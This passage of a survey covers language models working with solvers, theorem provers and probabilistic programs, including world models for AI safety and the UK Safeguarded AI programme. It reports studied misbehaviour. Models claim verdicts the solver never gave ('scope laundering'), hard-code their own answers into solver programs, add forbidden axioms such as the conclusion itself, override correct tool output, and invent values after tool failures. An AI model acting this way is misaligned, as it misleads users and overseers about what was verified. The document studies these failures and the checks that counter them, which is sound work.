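Some of the remaining unsupported verdicts came from premises that the language models had invented. The translation prompt encouraged this by instructing the models to write out a contract's unstated assumptions, which Z3 can't use otherwise. For a clause about returning materials on request, the resulting formulas included permissions and obligations surviving the end of the agreement, neither of which was in the clause.

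Wang and colleagues propose leaving the assumptions out at first and having the solver look for the smallest set of extra premises that would change "neutral" to a definite verdict. A lawyer would then accept or reject those premises. For the clause about permitted use, the lawyer would only have to answer whether the contract states the purpose of the disclosure. This would replace a hidden assumption with a specific question for someone qualified to answer it, but Wang and colleagues haven't tested it with lawyers.

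### Scope laundering

Claude was right 83.0% of the time when it judged its own formulas, compared with 74.5% when Z3 judged them, even though Z3 makes no logical mistakes. The likely reason is that Claude had also read the contract. If the formulas omit something, Z3 returns "neutral", but Claude can fill the gap from the text or from general knowledge and answer "entailed".

Wang and colleagues use the term "scope laundering" for cases in which a language model, asked for the result of running the solver, reports "entailed" or "contradicted" as if the formal logic had produced it, while Z3 returns "neutral" for the same formulas. They found it in all five language models, at rates from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% for Qwen without the invalid inputs. The opposite mistake, in which Z3 returned a correct, definite verdict but the language model overlooked a constraint in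 the formulas, was much rarer, at 0.7% to 4.4%.

These rates measure how often the reported verdict differs from the real one. They don't show whether a language model ignored its formulas or tried to work through them and made a mistake. Some of the laundered verdicts were also correct, so accuracy scores hide the problem. Whether or not the verdict is correct, the user sees one that appears to come from a proof when there is no proof. Ordinary software can prevent this by running the solver and passing on its result.

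### Tax rules edited to be complete

Another way to deal with gaps is to fill them before the language model starts. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) used a benchmark made of nine sections of US federal tax law, which the benchmark's creators had edited to be self-contained and unambiguous. For each of 100 invented cases, the language model had to work out how much tax somebody owed. It either calculated the amount itself or wrote the rules and the facts of the case in the logic-programming language Prolog. If the program failed or ran for more than 10 seconds, the system gave no answer.

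The researchers also assigned a dollar cost to errors. Overstating the tax costs the amount overpaid. Understating it costs a penalty of 20% of the shortfall, but only if the shortfall exceeds both $5,000 and 10% of the tax due. Failing to give an answer costs $270, the average cost of filing a return in the United States. The average cost over all cases is what a company that paid for its system's errors would have to charge per case to break even.

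| Language model | Method | Right | Wrong | No answer | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Direct answering | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,432 |
| o3 | Prolog rules and facts | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 |
| GPT-5 | Direct answering | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
| GPT-5 | Prolog rules and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 |
| GPT-5 | Prolog facts, rules translated by hand | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Direct answering | 74 | 26 | 0 | $304 |
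| DeepSeek-R1 | Prolog rules and facts | 38 | 10 | 52 | $250 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Two direct answers that agree | 66 | 12 | 22 | $94 |

GPT-5 got 23 fewer cases right with Prolog, but its average cost fell by more than half. When it answered directly, its average cost was slightly higher than that of a system that refused every case, although the margin of error on GPT-5's figure is almost as large as the figure. A few large mistakes can dominate these averages. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, left 56 cases unanswered when it wrote Prolog, but its 43 wrong answers raised its average cost to about $252,000.

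DeepSeek-R1 avoided errors most cheaply without Prolog, by answering directly twice and reporting a result only if the two answers agreed. The same check did little for o3, whose cost remained above $3,400.

The cost was lowest when people supplied the rules by hand and the language model only had to record the facts of each case, with five similar solved cases as examples. GPT-4.1 gained even more than GPT-5, rising from 39 right answers to 87. Part of this gain may come from the examples, since Jurayj and colleagues added them at the same time as the rules. Real tax law is also less complete than the edited sections, and the scoring adds no cost for an understatement of less than $5,000. Still, the low cost is good evidence that the method can work well when experts have settled what the rules mean.

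### Structure, numbers and inference

Experts can't complete the input in this way if the question is about an uncertain event. Suppose Ann beats Bob at tug-of-war. How likely is it that Ann is strong? The sentence reports one result and gives no probabilities. A probabilistic program for the question could be:

```
strong(p)  ~ flip(0.3)       for each player p
wins(p, q) ~ flip(0.9)       if only p is strong
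             flip(0.1)       if only q is strong
             flip(0.5)       otherwise
observe wins(Ann, Bob)
query   strong(Ann)
```

Here `flip(0.3)` is true 30% of the time. The program has a structure, in which strength affects who wins, and it has numbers, such as the 0.3. The engine does the inference. If Ann is strong, she wins with probability $0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.78$, and if she is not, with probability $0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.38$. Bayes' rule then gives

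$$P(\text{Ann strong} \mid \text{Ann wins}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.78}{0.3 \times 0.78 + 0.7 \times 0.38} = 0.468$$

If the user adds that Bob had beaten Cal, the program needs only one more `observe` line, and the answer rises to 49%, because beating a winner is slightly better evidence of strength.

Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023) proposed this division of labour in *From Word Models to World Models*, with tug-of-war as one example. In their system, a language model trained on code translates each sentence into a statement that defines background knowledge, records an observation or expresses a question. A separate engine computes the probabilities. They also had language models write new concepts and whole new world models, which are programs that describe how part of the world behaves. Their examples illustrate the idea but don't measure its accuracy. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as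 On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) continues this work with a system that writes new programs for each situation.

The 46.8% is exact, but it depends on an invented value, the 0.3 probability that a player is strong. If 10% of players are strong, the answer is 17%, and if half are, it is 70%. A user who can see the program can change this number and run it again. A model answering directly might also produce "about 47%", but without showing an assumption the user could question. A mistake in the program's structure is harder to notice than a wrong number. The program assumes that players always try their best, so if Bob was injured or not trying, no choice of these numbers would represent that properly.

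### How good the supplied numbers are

A prior is a probability or range that someone states before seeing the data. Supplying priors and calculating with them are different skills for a language model. Some tests provide all the relevant probabilities, whereas *OpenEstimate* (2025) asks about real-world quantities for which the language model has to infer the relevant information. Of the two skills, only supplying priors matters in a pipeline with an inference engine, since the engine does the calculating.

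The results so far are uneven. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), language models estimated regression coefficients and stated how uncertain they were about them. A regression coefficient measures how much an outcome changes with one factor when the others stay the same. Well-judged 95% intervals should contain the reference value about 19 times out of 20. The table shows how many of the models' intervals did.

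| Data set | Coefficients | Claude | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| California housing | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Breast cancer | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The numbers of coefficients are small, but one success in ten is far too low to be explained by chance. On the breast cancer data, Flash-Lite's median error was 4.59 times its stated standard deviation, when about 0.67 would be normal. A user who had checked its priors only on the diabetes data would have missed this problem.

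Priors from language models can be informative. In a test from *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems on a Benchmark?* (2026), Claude Opus predicted how well AI systems would score on a named benchmark before seeing any of their answers. Over 71 cases, its typical error was 13.6 percentage points, compared with 21.7 for always guessing 50%. Its predictions were about as accurate as an estimate based on eight of the system's own answers. Some of this accuracy may come from memory of published scores.

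Overconfidence matters because it determines how quickly data can correct a bad guess. In the simplest case, the measurements have a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the prior is a bell curve with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\tau$. After $n$ measurements with average $\bar{x}$, the best estimate is

$$\frac{n_0\,\mu_0 + n\,\bar{x}}{n_0 + n}, \qquad n_0 = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

The prior therefore counts as much as $n_0$ measurements. If the correct $n_0$ is eight, the prior and the data have equal weight after eight real measurements. But if the language model's prior has half the uncertainty it should, $n_0$ rises to 32 and the prior gets 80% of the weight after the same eight measurements. The engine applies the formula correctly in both cases. Priors from language models are therefore riskiest when there is little data and the prior largely determines the answer.

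### World models that people can inspect

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose using formal models of this kind to control powerful AI systems. Their approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to. For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the car, the road, the weather and other drivers, and the specification would include rules against causing injury.

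Engineers already write such models by hand for aircraft controllers. For more complicated surroundings, language models could write them as probabilistic programs, and Dalrymple and colleagues cite Wong's work as an example. They rank world models from level 0, which means no world model, to level 5, where the specification has to hold in every possible world. A trained simulator that nobody can read is at level 1. Programs written by a language model could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. Level 3 requires a full audit by subject experts. Dalrymple and colleagues list predictive accuracy as a main challenge for this approach.

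One objection is that the world is too complicated for anyone to confirm that a model of it is accurate. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather list the possible dangers and examine each one directly. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, is also sceptical of strong guarantees about the physical world. Dickson's examples include NASA's Perseverance lander, whose guarantees covered the onboard software but not the landing on Mars.

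Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection and gave three replies. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ per step, a system that it proves safe for $n$ steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

After 1,000 steps, this is 37% if $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 99.9% if $\varepsilon = 0.000001$. The guarantee depends on the value of $\varepsilon$, which someone also has to estimate.

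Their second reply is that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity must be operating in a world predictable enough to model. This is a reasonable argument that accurate world models can exist, but it doesn't show that people could read them. Even according to the proposal, it may be impossible to model human behaviour both accurately and understandably. The suggested alternative is to list a range of things people might do, without assigning probabilities, and require the system to be safe for all of them.

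The third reply is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and in a world model they are at least written down. This is the strongest of the three replies, and it applies equally to the 0.3 in the tug-of-war program. But it only supports the claim that people can find and dispute an assumption, which is much weaker than the claim that the assumption is true.

Nora Ammann, another of the proposal's authors, adds in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be reliable without being precise. For example, predicting only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is enough if the specification forbids anything above 60. Ammann also limits the claim to well-understood areas such as electricity grids and supply chains, and excludes chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds replied that it is "risible" to claim that such bounds are feasible if they also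 have to be useful. Widening a bound can always make it safe, but if the model allows any temperature up to 500 degrees, the verifier can't approve anything.

The two sides also disagree about machines that make DNA. In the talk, Hatfield-Dodds said that proving a sequence harmless to humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the original proposal, answered that the machine needs only a list of sequences approved by a safety board and a check that it makes nothing else. That property is much easier to prove, but the board must still make the biological judgment about which sequences are safe.

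### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

Dalrymple took these ideas to the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which is spending £59 million on a programme called Safeguarded AI. The original plan, from early 2024, was to demonstrate AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees in areas such as energy and clinical trials, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks each output against a specification.

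ARIA has since cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialised AI for the work. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose AI was improving so quickly that it would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, moves that money to tools for writing and checking formal models. Ammann, who now directs the programme, also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme will end in late 2027, and its first applications are in cybersecurity.

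Cybersecurity avoids much of the objection about world models, since a program's code is fully available and its language has defined rules. ARIA gives other reasons for choosing it, mainly the growing threat of AI-assisted attacks and the faster feedback that software provides. The plan still includes power grids, medical devices and scientific models of climate or disease. For the scientific models, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. Consistency is a much lower standard, since the scheduling problem with A and B reversed was also consistent.

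Under the plan, AI would produce far more proofs than people can read, so human reviewers would concentrate on the specifications and assumptions. ARIA is funding tools that point out edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions for them. Wang and colleagues propose something similar for lawyers, on a much smaller scale.

In the cybersecurity projects described on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, teams will build software components with computer-checked proofs of their main security properties, and must state which kinds of attack the proofs cover. A separate team will then try to break each component. If it succeeds with a kind of attack the builders left out, the proof is still valid, but the component is not secure.

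## Whether the language model keeps to its role

The argument for formal models also assumes that the language model only translates, and that the engine's result reaches the user unchanged. But the language model can also try to solve the problem itself, or misreport the result, as with the verdicts wrongly attributed to Z3 in the contract study. A developer can describe the intended role in the prompt, or enforce it with software that either prevents the language model from doing anything else or rejects its output if it does. Experiments from 2026 suggest that prompting alone often fails.

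### Solving the problem in the reasoning trace

In their study of "solver-like behavior", Amonkar and colleagues examined traces, the written reasoning that a reasoning model produces before its program. They took 100 problems from each of four benchmarks: finding meeting times, planning visits to friends, logic-grid puzzles and BlocksWorld. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B wrote programs in Python, Z3 or PDDL, which gave 2,000 traces in all. The Python and Z3 prompts told them to let the program solve the problem and not to solve it in prose. (The PDDL prompt asked for a formal model without adding this instruction.)

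A paragraph counted as solving if it assigned, tested or ruled out values for the unknowns. In the three-talk problem, "each talk needs a slot number" is translation, but "C can't be first, so suppose A is" is solving. Another language model, Gemma 4 31B, labelled every paragraph, and its labels matched a human's on 103 of the 110 paragraphs the human checked.

Solving appeared in 85% of the traces and took up 24% of all reasoning tokens. In 77% of the traces, the solving passages contained a complete answer before the engine ran. The amount of solving grew with problem size for meeting planning and logic puzzles, where handing the search to the engine should save the most work. For meeting planning, it rose from about 3,900 tokens per trace in the smallest third of problems to about 11,000 in the largest third.

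How much of the solving the language model did itself also depended on the formal language. In meeting planning, solving took up 38% of the average trace when the model wrote a Python program and 18% when it wrote a Z3 program. Z3 searches for the order of the visits itself, but in Python the language model has to program that search, and it often tried out orders while writing the program.

This would merely waste tokens if the program always computed the answer from scratch. Usually it did, but 163 of the 1,791 programs that ran (9%) took some or all of the answer from the trace. They did so in different ways, which the example of the three talks can illustrate. Suppose the user asks for a valid schedule and the language model settles on CAB in its trace, although C may not go first. Suppose also that any constraints it then writes are correct.

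| Type of program | What it does | Result | Programs in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded | Prints CAB | CAB, which is wrong | 47 |
| Partly fixed | Sets `C = 1` and searches for A and B | No solution | 88 |
| Steered | Tries CAB first, then the other orders | A valid order | 28 |
| Independent | Searches all orders | A valid order | 1,628 |

The real programs followed much the same pattern. When the answer in the trace was wrong, none of the 19 hard-coded programs was right, and only 1 of the 13 partly fixed ones was. Both steered programs were right, as were 32% of the 84 independent ones.

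An independent program doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Another 37 of those 84 programs printed the same wrong answer as the trace, even though they had computed it rather than copied it. Most likely, the language model misread a condition and used the same misreading in both its trace and its program, although the labels may also have missed some subtle copying.

Ordinary testing cannot detect a hard-coded program when the language model's guess is right. All 26 hard-coded programs with a correct answer in the trace passed. A developer who looked only at the scores would conclude that a solver had found those answers, but the language model had found them and the program only printed them.

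GPT-OSS wrote all 47 of the hard-coded programs, with none from DeepSeek or Qwen. Forty were for meeting planning in Python, where they made up 40% of GPT-OSS's programs, and the other seven were for BlocksWorld, also in Python. The rate of hard-coding could be very different in language models outside the study. Amonkar and colleagues could not measure it for the leading commercial models because their developers release at most a summary of the reasoning trace.

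On the same problem, accuracy was no lower when the language model did more solving in its trace. Programs crashed 25% of the time when the trace contained no solving and 12% of the time when it contained some. Working through a problem may help a language model write code that runs, so there is a case for checking the program without restricting the trace.

### Hiding the values until the program runs

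Amonkar and colleagues first tried stronger instructions, adding one of two warnings to the prompt, each with an example of what to avoid. The share of the average trace spent on solving fell by about a quarter, but accuracy did not change. The number of hard-coded meeting programs GPT-OSS wrote fell from 40 to 0 with the first warning and to 1 with the second. The number of partly hard-coded programs rose from 11 to 15 with the first warning and fell to 7 with the second. Some programs now contained a search but still followed an order of visits that the model had chosen in its trace.

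Putting five problems into one prompt did not work well either. It cut the solving per problem by 62%, but cut all other reasoning by about as much, and accuracy fell by 6 percentage points.

The method that worked was to withhold the values. Ordinary software replaced every name, day, time and duration with a placeholder. A request to find half an hour for Judy and Nicole on Monday became a request to find `D1` for `Person1` and `Person2` on `Day1`, between `T3` and `T5`. `Person2` was busy from `T3` to `T2` and from `T4` to `T6`. The numbers were shuffled, so `T2` could be later than `T3`. The language model then had to write the structure of the problem in these terms:

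```
busy = {"Person2": [("T3", "T2"), ("T4", "T6")]}
opens, closes = VALUES["T3"], VALUES["T5"]
length = VALUES["D1"]
```

The table `VALUES`, which sets `T3` to 9:00 and `D1` to 30 minutes, exists only when the program runs. The language model can still work out that the first free moment is `T2`, but not whether the gap before `T4` is long enough, because that depends on numbers it was never given.

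Amonkar and colleagues tested this with GPT-OSS and Qwen on the calendar and meeting problems. The average number of tokens used for solving fell by 97%, from 2,820 to 78. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, which is within the margin of error. The largest gain was in GPT-OSS's Python programs for the meeting problems, whose accuracy rose from 66% to 82%. Placeholders fixed 28 problems there, and in 13 of them the original program had taken its answer from the trace.

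A language model that is told not to solve a problem still has all the information it needs to solve it. Replacing that information with placeholders makes it impossible for the model to hard-code the answer, even if it ignores the instruction. A database pipeline that shows the model table definitions but no rows withholds the data in the same way, without any extra work.

Placeholders have drawbacks. They made Qwen's reasoning 54% longer, partly because it covered odd cases that the hidden values might include, such as a meeting that ends at 24:00, although GPT-OSS's reasoning became 31% shorter. The method also requires values that software can separate from the structure. It would do little for a logic puzzle, since changing "the dog owner lives next to the red house" to "the owner of `Pet1` lives next to the `Colour2` house" leaves the puzzle just as solvable. Placeholders also don't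 prevent mistranslation. If the program leaves out one of Nicole's meetings, the engine will book over it whether or not the times were hidden.

### Translation and proof in separate calls

Another way to separate the roles is to give translation and reasoning to different model calls. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested this with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems, 203 from the FOLIO benchmark and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. Each problem consists of premises in English and a conclusion to be judged true, false or uncertain. The language model had to express the premises in Lean as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, and then prove the conclusion or its negation from them.

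In the one-pass version, a single call wrote the axioms, the theorem and the proof. In the two-stage version, one call wrote the axioms and the theorem and left the proof blank. A second call received this file with instructions to fill in the proof without changing the axioms or the theorem. Lean checked the result, and the language model had up to three attempts at each stage. The table gives percentages, with accuracy calculated only over the outputs that Lean accepted.

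| Language model | Problems | Right, one pass | Right, two stages | Same answer in three runs, one pass | Same answer in three runs, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | FOLIO | 85.3 | 69.9 | 93.6 | 71.9 |
| GPT-5 | Multi-LogiEval | 72.2 | 59.1 | 82.0 | 61.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | FOLIO | 86.6 | 76.4 | 92.1 | 68.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Multi-LogiEval | 70.5 | 65.7 | 83.0 | 64.6 |

Splitting the work into two stages made the results worse in every row and made definite answers less trustworthy. When GPT-5 answered "true" or "false" on FOLIO, it was right 94% of the time in one pass but only about 70% in two stages. The translations varied from run to run. In one problem, the premise "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" became a statement about at least one person in one run and about everyone in another.

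The two language models failed in different ways. In 107 of its 909 two-stage runs, GPT-5 added an axiom in the second stage despite being told not to. Claude Opus 4.5 classified 105 of these additions, and in 59 the new axiom was the conclusion GPT-5 was supposed to prove. Others were general knowledge, inventions or statements that contradicted the premises. Lean accepted the proofs because a statement follows from any set of axioms that includes it. GPT-5 seems to have added axioms mostly after failing to find a proof, since on problems where it added one in only some runs, those runs took more attempts than the others.

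DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the file in the second stage. Its errors were already in the translation. In one FOLIO problem, a premise says that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. Proving the conclusion requires a rule connecting medals won in a city with medals won at the games held there. GPT-5 kept the distinction between the city and the event, couldn't prove the conclusion and added it as an axiom, but still answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the Olympics, identical to the conclusion, which made the proof trivial, as it had noted in its trace. The answer, "true", was correct, and the automatic judge did not detect the mistranslation.

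The second stage was another language model, not a solver, so this is not evidence against giving the reasoning to an engine. That model received the original English text along with the axioms, and it could rewrite the whole file. Kim and colleagues called the first-stage translation "locked", but only an instruction protected it. Lean checked the finished proof but did not compare its axioms with those from the first stage. A theorem prover cannot add a premise, so given GPT-5's faithful translation of the Olympic problem, it would have found no proof either way and returned "cannot be determined".

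The design may also have encouraged the extra axioms. If the first call left out a necessary rule, the language model could not send the file back for correction during the second call, so it could only give up or break the instruction. In a single call, it could revise its axioms and its proof together.

That freedom could also have let it change the axioms to fit an answer it had already chosen. Kim and colleagues tested for this by telling the language models which answer to prove and running each problem in both directions. A faithful translation should allow a proof in at most one direction. After they removed FOLIO problems with faulty premises or labels, the language models proved at most four of the remaining problems in both directions in any condition. They usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof. Multi-LogiEval had up to 11 such problems, but many of these came from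 ambiguous questions or from translations that reversed the statement to be proved. The results show little sign of deliberate-looking manipulation, but the judge missed the Olympic mistranslation and probably missed others.

### Rejecting a proof that adds an axiom

Software can enforce the instruction that GPT-5 broke. *Comparator*, a tool from Lean's developer, Lean FRO, checks a submission against a trusted file that states the theorem without a proof. Comparator accepts the submission only if it proves exactly the same theorem, uses no axioms outside a permitted list and passes Lean's own check. It also compares every definition that the theorem depends on, so a submission can't make the theorem easier by redefining a term. If the permitted list had been the first-stage axioms, a check like this would have rejected every proof that relied on an axiom GPT-5 had added.

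*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a test in which AI systems try to prove mathematical conjectures, uses Comparator in this way. The AI system works in one sealed environment, where it can change anything, including its copy of Lean. Comparator runs in another, with a clean copy of Lean that the AI system can't reach, so the test doesn't depend on the AI system following the rules.

Comparator cannot check whether the trusted theorem matches what its author meant, so it would not have caught DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation. It also cannot fully check a task that leaves a definition open. Lean FRO's example is a challenge to supply a statement and prove it equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The intended reply is "true" or "false", but someone could supply the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. Lean FRO therefore requires a further check, possibly by a person, for such tasks.

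A developer can limit what the language model can write in the file instead of checking the file afterwards. Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, does this for questions about tables. Ordinary software looks up values and writes them into a Lean file as axioms, together with previously approved rules for what each kind of table entry means. The language model supplies only an answer and the steps of a proof, which the software inserts into fixed places in the file, so the model has nowhere to write an axiom. If Lean rejects every allowed attempt at the proof, the system declines to answer.

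When the formal version of each question was written in advance, the system answered all 120 test questions correctly. The same language model with the same lookup tools, but without Lean, got 114 right. The difference was larger when Ren altered the tables to contradict well-known facts. The system always followed the table, while Claude Sonnet with the tools alone did so 80% to 90% of the time. Enforcement removed the invented premises, but the language model could still mistranslate a question. When it also had to do the translation, Claude Sonnet got 3.3% of the questions wrong and Claude Opus got 1.7% wrong.

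### When the language model has the last word

A correct result from the engine can still get lost on the way to the user. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, studied language models that can run Python code while they reason about mathematics and then write the final answer themselves. One problem asks for the smallest distance $a$ between the origin and the curve $y = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 - 9$, and wants the value of $a^2$. With $u = x^2$, the squared distance is

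$$u + \left(\tfrac{u}{2} - 9\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{4}u^2 - 8u + 81$$

which is smallest at $u = 16$, where it equals 17. The program returned 17. The language model had reached 18 in its own reasoning, and it answered 18.

In every combination of four language models and four sets of problems, at least 15% of the wrong answers came from the language model overruling correct code. The language models were small open ones, so the rate may be lower for stronger systems. A pipeline that returns the engine's result directly can't make this error, but it also loses the cases where a language model is right to overrule a faulty program. Xu and colleagues therefore told the language model to accept the result if it wrote the code with high confidence and to reconsider otherwise, which raised average accuracy by 4 to 7.5 points.

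A language model can also invent a result when the engine returns nothing usable. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts that only a software tool could supply, such as the balance of a fictional bank account. They told the language model to base its answer on the value the tool returned, then made the tool fail. Over 688 questions, 14.1% of replies either stated a value that the tool had not supplied or gave a false reason for withholding one, such as a nonexistent policy. The rate depended heavily on how the tool failed.

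| What the tool returned | Status it reported | Unsupported value or false reason |
|---|---|---|
| A blacked-out value | OK | 45.3% |
| A garbled value | OK | 23.3% |
| An outdated or unavailable value | OK | 18.6% |
| Data without the requested field | OK | 14.0% |
| An empty result | OK | 8.1% |
| A reply cut off before the value | OK | 3.5% |
| A server error | Error | 0% |
| A timeout | Error | 0% |

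The last two rows are encouraging for formal models, because engines normally report a timeout or a syntax error as such, and the language model never hid a failure that the tool had labelled. A query that runs but returns an empty result is more dangerous, as is a program that turns "unknown" into a blank.

Sethi and colleagues reduced the rate to 0.87% by requiring the language model to begin its reply with a line stating whether the retrieval had worked. Telling it to check the data, without giving it a way to declare failure, left the rate at 6.5%. They ran the full set of tests on only one language model, which is now old, but three others also produced unsupported values.

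The status line still depends on the language model following an instruction, and it worked less well with the prompt of CrewAI, a widely used framework for building AI agents, where 6% of replies still went wrong. But ordinary software can read the line and could automatically reject replies that leave it out, almost half of which contained unsupported values. Better still, the software could check the engine's output before the language model sees it and replace a blank or garbled value with a clear error.

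### Letting code state the conclusion

Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, treat narration as a separate step that can fail after everything else has worked. In their case, a solver decides a yes/no question, with a certificate that another program can check. The certificate establishes that the solver's verdict is right, but not that the language model then reports it correctly.

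Let $v$ be the verdict and $\rho$ the rule that turns it into an answer. If the scheduling question is "Must A be first?" and the solver looks for a schedule that satisfies the premises but in which A is not first, then $\rho(\text{no solution})$ is "yes" and $\rho(\text{solution found})$ is "no". Suppose the true verdict is "no solution". A narration can go wrong in two ways, and the table shows which automatic checks would detect each one.

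| Check | "No solution exists, so A need not be first" | "A solution exists, so A need not be first" |
|---|---|---|
| Does the stated verdict match the solver's? | Missed | Caught |
| Does the conclusion fit the stated verdict? | Caught | Missed |
| Does the conclusion equal $\rho(v)$? | Caught | Caught |

Huang and Deng prove that only a check with access to both the real verdict and the stated conclusion can catch every wrong conclusion without rejecting right ones. If a narration repeats the verdict correctly, the check in the first row gives the same result whether the conclusion is right or wrong. If a narration gets both the verdict and the conclusion wrong but keeps them consistent, the check in the second row cannot distinguish it from a correct report of the opposite verdict.

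The software must compute $\rho(v)$ to make the comparison in the third row, so it could print that value instead of the language model's conclusion. Their main result is that if the translation is faithful, the verdict is correct, and fixed code derives the conclusion from the verdict, then the user receives the right conclusion whatever the language model writes. In the earlier formula for the chance of a right answer, $P(N \mid T, C)$ becomes 1.

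Huang and Deng had five open language models, with 8 to 20 billion parameters, report verdicts on small logic formulas. Without interference, four made no mistakes, and Llama 3.1 8B stated the wrong conclusion in 4 of 240 cases. Hostile text in the material that a model read could make it contradict a verified verdict, and a warning in the prompt made this less common but did not prevent it. Using a template to report verdicts is an easy precaution against a rare error in a system that reads only trusted text, but it is much more important in one that reads documents from strangers.

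The guarantee covers only answers that code can derive from the verdict. A template can print "Yes, A must be first", but it cannot explain in plain language why C's position forces this. An explanation from a language model may still be wrong or contradict the printed answer.

Reports full of figures need a less rigid method, because users want sentences and not just a list of numbers. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025), a proposal from the World Bank, lets the language model write the text but has other software check the numbers. A database first supplies a set of records, each with an identifier, a value and a unit. For example, a record might contain the figure for economic growth in the Philippines in 2024, 5.7%. The language model attaches the record's identifier to the number in its text. Before the text appears on screen, the display software looks up the record and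 compares the two values under a stated rule, such as an exact match or rounding to one decimal place. It marks the number as verified only if they match.

The language model can't add this mark itself. The software ignores any tick or "verified" that the model types, and it leaves a number without an identifier unmarked even if the number is right. The language model that counted the 100 visible rows of a 343-row result would therefore get no mark for its total, unless a record contained that figure.

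The matching rule has to suit the subject. If it allows rounding to whole numbers, 6% counts as a verified figure for the Philippines. That may be acceptable in a news article, but the same rounding would not be acceptable for a drug dose. Which numbers get tagged still depends on the language model, and if it tags few of them, most of a correct report will look unreliable.

The mark applies only to the number. "Growth collapsed to 5.7%" would pass the check even if growth had risen that year. Solatorio warns that users may take the mark as a guarantee of the whole statement.
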